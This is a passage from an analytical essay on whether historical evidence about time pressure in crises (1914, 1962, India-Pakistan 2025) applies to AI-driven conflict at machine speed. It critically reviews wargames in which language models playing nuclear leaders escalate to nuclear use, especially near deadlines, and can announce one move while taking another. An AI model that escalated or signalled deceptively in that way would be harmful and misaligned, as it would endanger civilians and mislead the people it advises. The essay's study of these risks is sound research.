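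The hurry also has simpler explanations. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so even without AI, a missile fired by either one can arrive within minutes, and the side under attack has to judge quickly what it might be carrying. Better detection could have helped as easily as it hurt, because if Pakistan's radars had picked up an incoming missile a minute sooner, its commanders would have had another minute to work out what it was.

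The fighting stopped after the two armies' heads of operations spoke by telephone on 10 May. That call depended on people in both countries being willing to stop, and on a connection fast enough to keep up with the crisis.

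## Do the historical findings apply to crises at machine speed?

Some of the historical findings apply at machine speed, when computers sense, recommend or act faster than a person can follow each step. Which ones apply depends mostly on what people still do in the crisis. We can't learn much about software from evidence about hurried and frightened ministers. But the advantage of striking first can drive a crisis whether a person or a program gives the order.

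### What a finding needs in order to transfer

Applying a finding from one setting to another, which researchers call transfer, works only if the same cause operates in both. If stress made the leaders of 1914 see fewer choices, we can expect the same in a new crisis only if someone in it is under stress.

For the historical findings to apply, the new case also has to involve a similar range of time. Suppose drivers hit a pedestrian more often when they have two seconds to brake than when they have four. That wouldn't help us compare good and bad drivers who have a tenth of a second, because nobody can react that fast, so they would all hit the pedestrian.

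Finally, other conditions have to be similar enough that time pressure has the same effect. Haste might, for example, make leaders more aggressive towards a weak opponent but more careful with one that could destroy their cities.

The range of time is the hardest condition to meet. The International Crisis Behavior data record time in whole days. The documents of 1914 and 1962 sometimes let historians date a message to the hour. The experiment on hurried decisions studied choices made in seconds, but the stakes were low. The historical record contains little more than a handful of false alarms like Petrov's in which people had a few minutes to make a decision that could kill millions. All of them ended well, but this record may be skewed, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left few people to study it.

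We also can't fill the gap by assuming that each cut in time does the same kind of harm. Cutting a month to a week may leave a government no time for a round of consultation, and cutting a week to an hour may leave it no time to check its facts. Cutting ten minutes to a tenth of a second removes the person from the decision, so further cuts can't worsen that person's thinking.

### Who is still deciding?

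A leader may decide with advice from an AI system. A person may only supervise a system that acts unless someone stops it, as some air defences already can. Or systems may act alone, and people find out afterwards. The table gives a judgement on whether each way time pressure can lead to escalation still applies in each arrangement.

| Route to escalation | A leader decides with AI advice | A person only supervises | Systems act alone |
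|---|---|---|---|
| Worse thinking | Survives, with too much trust in the AI as an extra cause | Survives only if the supervisor has time to think at all | Doesn't survive in its human form, since nobody is there to feel stress |
| Incentive to move first | Survives | Survives | Survives if the system's instructions reward striking first |
| Lost time for messages | Survives, though AI might speed up some messages | Survives and probably gets worse | Survives between governments, though machines could have faster links of their own |

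### Worse thinking

The evidence on stress applies best when a leader still makes the decision. A president with an AI adviser can be as tired and frightened as Bethmann was in 1914. The adviser might help by suggesting a blockade on the first morning, when everyone else is talking about an air strike. It might also give a hurried president a ready-made answer, so that he stops looking for others. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that such tools will be fundamentally destabilising because they replace human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. That seems too strong, since much of the human intuition in July 1914 was wrong.

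There is some evidence that people trust an AI warning too much once it has a good record. In an undergraduate research project, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. They had a minute and 45 seconds per crisis to read 25 warning signs and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also read advice that they believed came from an AI.

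In the last crisis the warning signs looked mild, but the advice put the chance of a North Korean attack at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31 per cent launched, compared with 9 per cent of those without an AI and 9 per cent of those who had seen the AI make one bad mistake earlier.

The groups were small, so the 31 per cent represents only about 11 people. Everyone had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show whether haste made people more trusting. No group received the same advice from a human expert, and people may trust any adviser who has been right before. Even so, the experiment points to a problem that the older evidence barely covers. Kennedy's advisers disagreed with one another, which gave him reasons to doubt each of them. If his staff had all relied on one AI assessment, he might have heard the same mistake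 from everyone.

Studies of how ministers reason under stress are of little use for understanding how people supervise machines. A supervisor doesn't have to come up with options, as a leader does, but has to notice that the machine is wrong and stop it in time. If a system fires five seconds after it identifies a target, and the supervisor needs twenty seconds to understand the display, staying calm will hardly help.

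RAND, an American research institute, suggests learning instead from past cases in which autonomous systems hit friendly or civilian targets. In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot air-defence battery mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. That case involved a person, a machine and a very short deadline, so in those respects it is closer to a machine-speed crisis than anything in the telegrams of 1914. But a mistake by one battery during a war is very different from a crisis between governments.

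When systems act alone, nobody is there to feel crisis stress, but software can still do worse with less time. A chess program, for example, usually plays weaker moves if it has to stop searching sooner. This effect comes from how the software computes, so Holsti's findings about leaders neither support nor explain it.

When an autonomous weapon acts in a crisis, people have already done most of the thinking that matters, when they wrote its instructions. They may have had years to do it, like the staff officers who prepared the mobilisation plans of 1914. So the research on rigid war plans may be more relevant to autonomous weapons than the research on stress.

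### The incentive to move first

A government can be tempted to strike first without any stress at all. Suppose p is the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Let B be what a state would save by striking before that attack instead of after it, and let C be the cost of starting a war that wouldn't otherwise have happened. Striking first looks worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

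p > C ÷ (B + C)

If an unnecessary war would cost nine times what a successful first strike would save, a state should strike only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that an attack is coming. If new weapons make a successful first strike nine times as valuable, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. The enemy can make the same calculation, so if its threshold falls, the state has another reason to expect an attack.

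This calculation does not include stress or the identity of the decision-maker, so it works the same way for a president, an officer watching a screen, or a program set to follow the rule. Time matters only indirectly, because a government that can wait can check its warning and get a better estimate of p.

The logic therefore transfers, but the historical frequency of pre-emption may not. Reiter found few pre-emptive wars, which he attributed mainly to the political cost of striking first, part of C in the formula. Leaders consider that cost without being told to, but a program takes it into account only if a person has included it. Systems acting alone might therefore pre-empt more readily than governments have. They might also pre-empt less, because a designer can forbid it altogether and working software won't break the rule out of fear.

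Beliefs about technology can lower the threshold before a crisis begins. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) finds that today's discussion of AI reflects a belief in the offensive much like the one Europeans held before 1914. He also notes that a government can count its rival's ships and missiles but has no good way to tell how well the rival's software would perform in battle.

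Mistaken beliefs about the offensive may be the part of the 1914 evidence that applies best to AI, because governments can hold them for years and they can do damage in both slow and fast crises.

### Lost time for messages

In the Stanford model, each side needs time to perceive the other's move before it replies. Machines can make far more moves in that time. Suppose two automated air-defence systems exchange a move every two seconds, while a message between the two capitals takes ten minutes to write, translate and read. By the time the first explanation is read, the systems have made 300 moves and the situation it describes no longer exists.

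The problem is mildest when leaders make every important decision themselves, because they can at least wait for an answer before their next move. A supervisor usually can't wait for one, since he doesn't speak for his government and has no line to the other side. Systems acting alone could in principle exchange messages within milliseconds, but enemies would have to agree on a format beforehand and have some reason to believe the messages.

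RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially signals of de-escalation. An admiral may see a retreating ship as conciliatory, while a program not designed to recognise a retreat might register only that the ship is harder to hit. According to an article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, humans and machines will have to deter each other, and machines will also have to deter other machines.

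The historical evidence for this route to escalation is thin. The crossed telegrams of 1914 and the depth-charge signals that B-59 misread in 1962 show that a late or missing message can be dangerous, but not how often it causes escalation. That frequency is also unknown for crises with faster weapons.

### Games with fast or unfamiliar machines

Researchers have used wargames because there are no real crises at machine speed to study. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports an early wargame. Players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and the speed of those systems led to escalation that nobody intended. Players also adjusted their systems' autonomy to signal resolve.

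The second result resembles Sazonov's advice in 1914 to smash the telephone. A commander who switches his weapons to automatic also makes it harder to back down, and he wants the enemy to know it. People may therefore deliberately give up time to reconsider so that their threats are more believable.

RAND called the work exploratory and said planners should run more games. This was a single wargame, and RAND's summary doesn't describe a second version with slower systems. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from the scenario or the players.

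The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, ran a more controlled test with human players in 2023. *Algorithmic Stability* reports two games with 29 people, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. They advised an imaginary nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, one that knew how far the rival had built AI into its armed forces and intelligence services, and one that knew only that the rival had some AI.

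The crisis ran for three rounds, from a diplomatic confrontation to limited strikes on the ally and then to heavy conventional attacks on both countries. CSIS had scripted the rival to escalate whatever the players did. In the opening round the two groups chose equally forceful responses on average. They also didn't differ significantly in almost any other comparison, including how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. The exception was that, in the last round, players who didn't know the rival's AI capabilities chose a stronger conventional response.

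CSIS concludes that its findings run against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with about 15 people in each group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is very large, roughly the gap between an average player and one more hawkish than five-sixths of the others. The players also discussed the crisis in groups, so their choices weren't fully independent. The one statistically significant result may be a false positive, because CSIS made at least six comparisons. If those comparisons were independent and AI affected none of them, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26 per cent.

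More importantly, CSIS varied what players knew about the rival's AI but did not vary the speed of events. Its results are some evidence about fear of an unfamiliar opponent, but very little about time pressure.

The players' comments may be more useful than the statistics. They looked for ways to slow the crisis down and give diplomacy more time. Some wanted to attack the rival's decision-making systems for this reason, so that it couldn't retaliate at machine speed. Others worried that attacks on its communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving even worse advice. These players assumed that slowing the machines was worth some military risk, but they didn't have to test that assumption against an opponent who was actually moving faster than they were.

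### A fixed end in 21 simulated nuclear crises

The closest direct evidence on deadlines and AI comes from games with no human players. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an action and chose its actual one, which could be different. The models picked from 30 descriptions of actions. Payne gave each a score that the models couldn't see, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack. Using a nuclear weapon on a military target scored 450. A side gained territory by acting more forcefully than its opponent, and it won outright if its lead reached five points.

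Nine of the 21 games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a fixed end after 12, 15 or 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines than in open-ended ones. Its median peak score was 175 in the open-ended games, which corresponds to moving nuclear weapons forward, and 900 in the games with deadlines, which falls between threatening the enemy's cities and giving a final warning. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. The other two models changed much less in how forcefully they acted.

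| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline | Average action score, open-ended | Average action score, with deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits that would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on that turn. It used a nuclear weapon and won. Part of its stated reasoning for the move was that "there is no future turn to recover".

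King's College London's announcement of the research, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), calls this the "deadline effect". The name is right because the score was about to become final, while the time the models needed to think and the time they had stayed the same. Payne counted the deadline in turns, and a model went through the same steps on the last turn as on the first.

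An attacker also risks much less at the end of a game than at the end of an ultimatum. The opponent couldn't retaliate after turn 15 because the game was over, whereas Russia still had an army when Germany's twelve-hour ultimatum expired in 1914. A government that used a nuclear weapon just before a deadline would have to face the consequences, so Payne's rules probably make a final gamble look better than it would in a real crisis.

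The deadline may not have caused the change. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the rest of the story, because he built them into particular scenarios. His lists of open-ended games and games with deadlines have no scenarios in common. The open-ended scenarios concern alliances and shifts in power. In one scenario with a deadline, players are told that the side that strikes first will probably survive and the side that hesitates faces annihilation. In another, they are told that defeat means the end of their nation's independence and that they must consider all options.

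The timing is another reason for doubt. Half of the games with deadlines ended more than two turns before the deadline. In the first-strike scenario, GPT-5.2 made one of its most extreme choices on turn 5 of a possible 15, and Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear war on turn 4. The warning of annihilation explains those moves at least as well as the turn limit does.

The contest over minerals is a fairer test, since its instructions don't mention national survival. GPT-5.2 peaked at 450 and 725 in its two minerals games, and never went above 450 in the open-ended games. This suggests that a deadline can raise the model's peak score even when its country's existence isn't threatened, though by less than the jump from 175 to 900 implies, and two games are too few to settle it. Payne also says that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario when he didn't enforce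 the deadline. That would be a better comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario.

All the totals are small. The 17 per cent is one result out of six, and two of those six come from a single game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond talking about nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents in the two kinds of game. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, but both times because a random accident built into Payne's rules escalated the action it had chosen, which was a final warning in one case and a campaign of battlefield nuclear strikes in the other.

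Another set of tests shows why one run of each game isn't enough. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.2, a large set of nuclear-policy questions, repeating each question five times. On escalation questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. Three of the eight models became more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. The tests didn't vary time pressure. But if a couple of sentences can change a model's answer, the wording of Payne's scenarios could have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour too.

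OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these may behave differently. Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the ones he tested.

His games also differ from the historical record, so we should be careful about applying findings from either one to the other. Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions as time ran out in 1962, but in 329 turns of play, no model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even a symbolic one. So the games are better evidence of what an AI adviser might recommend as a deadline approaches than of what a president would do.

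### Does history understate the danger?

In 1914 and 1962, leaders and officers had moments when they could still change course. If machines act within seconds, these moments may disappear, and evidence from crises that had them will make fast crises look safer than they are.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a research institute in Washington, reports that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", in which combat becomes too fast for people and armed forces have to let machines control it. People might then be unable to manage escalation and could find it harder to end the war. Competition could lead governments into this even if none wanted it, because the side that kept people in charge would expect to lose.

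Financial markets have already faced a similar problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in trading one important futures contract helped stop the fall. The exchange could impose that pause because everyone trading the contract used its system, but no one has that kind of authority over two hostile armies.

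Singer argues that hypersonic gliders, which AI helps to steer around sensors and defences, will cut the time people have to make a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to under ten. A president with six minutes might have to act on the kind of early idea that Kennedy's advisers had days to drop. Singer's figure may be too low for a country with warning satellites, which should still detect the exhaust of the rocket that launches the glider. But radars would confirm the attack later, and the target would stay unclear for longer.

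### Or does it overstate the danger?

Although Singer worries about speed, he also argues that leaders will keep the decisions that matter for themselves and take the time they need. He thinks politicians are far too sure of their own judgement to hand their most important decision to a machine, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to do so than elected ones. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests wouldn't reveal a secret programme, but these fit his claim that China's leaders want AI to help them control their forces from Beijing.

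Fast fighting also doesn't have to rush political decisions. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American drones hunted for hidden Iranian missiles and drones before Iran could fire them. Singer quotes a military analysis that called this cycle a "90-second war", but the fighting went on for months. Politicians had plenty of time even though the officers involved had almost none. However, this war had already started, and only one of the two countries had nuclear weapons.

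Governments can also build in delay. They could require a human order before any automated weapon fires across a border, or have their systems stop after a set number of shots until an officer restarts them. CSIS's players looked for this kind of delay without being told to. CSIS adds that wars are rare in the historical record, so an algorithm trained on it would usually predict that a crisis will not end in war. That is reassuring only if designers don't adjust the algorithm, and they may make a warning system sound the alarm more readily because missing a real attack would be worse than a false alarm.

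A country risks little by delaying if its forces will survive the wait. If they might not, the delay gives the enemy a reason to strike first, and officers will press to remove the delay. So whether governments keep such pauses depends on the incentive to move first, which can cause escalation even without human stress. Governments may also choose to give up the pauses, as RAND's players did when they used autonomy to show resolve. Payne cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them.

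The two sides of this argument partly address different decisions. Singer expects leaders to keep control of nuclear weapons, while CNAS is concerned about conventional combat moving too fast for the people in charge of it. Both could be right about the same crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev never gave up their authority in October 1962, but the crew of B-59 nearly used a nuclear torpedo without consulting either leader. A clash between automated systems could likewise make a crisis much worse while two leaders were being briefed, even if both kept their full authority.

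The historical evidence is therefore reassuring only if a president who controls the final order can also stop his own systems and has some reason to believe that the enemy is stopping too. In May 2025 two officers could arrange a halt to the fighting between India and Pakistan by telephone because the forces on both sides still waited for human orders.
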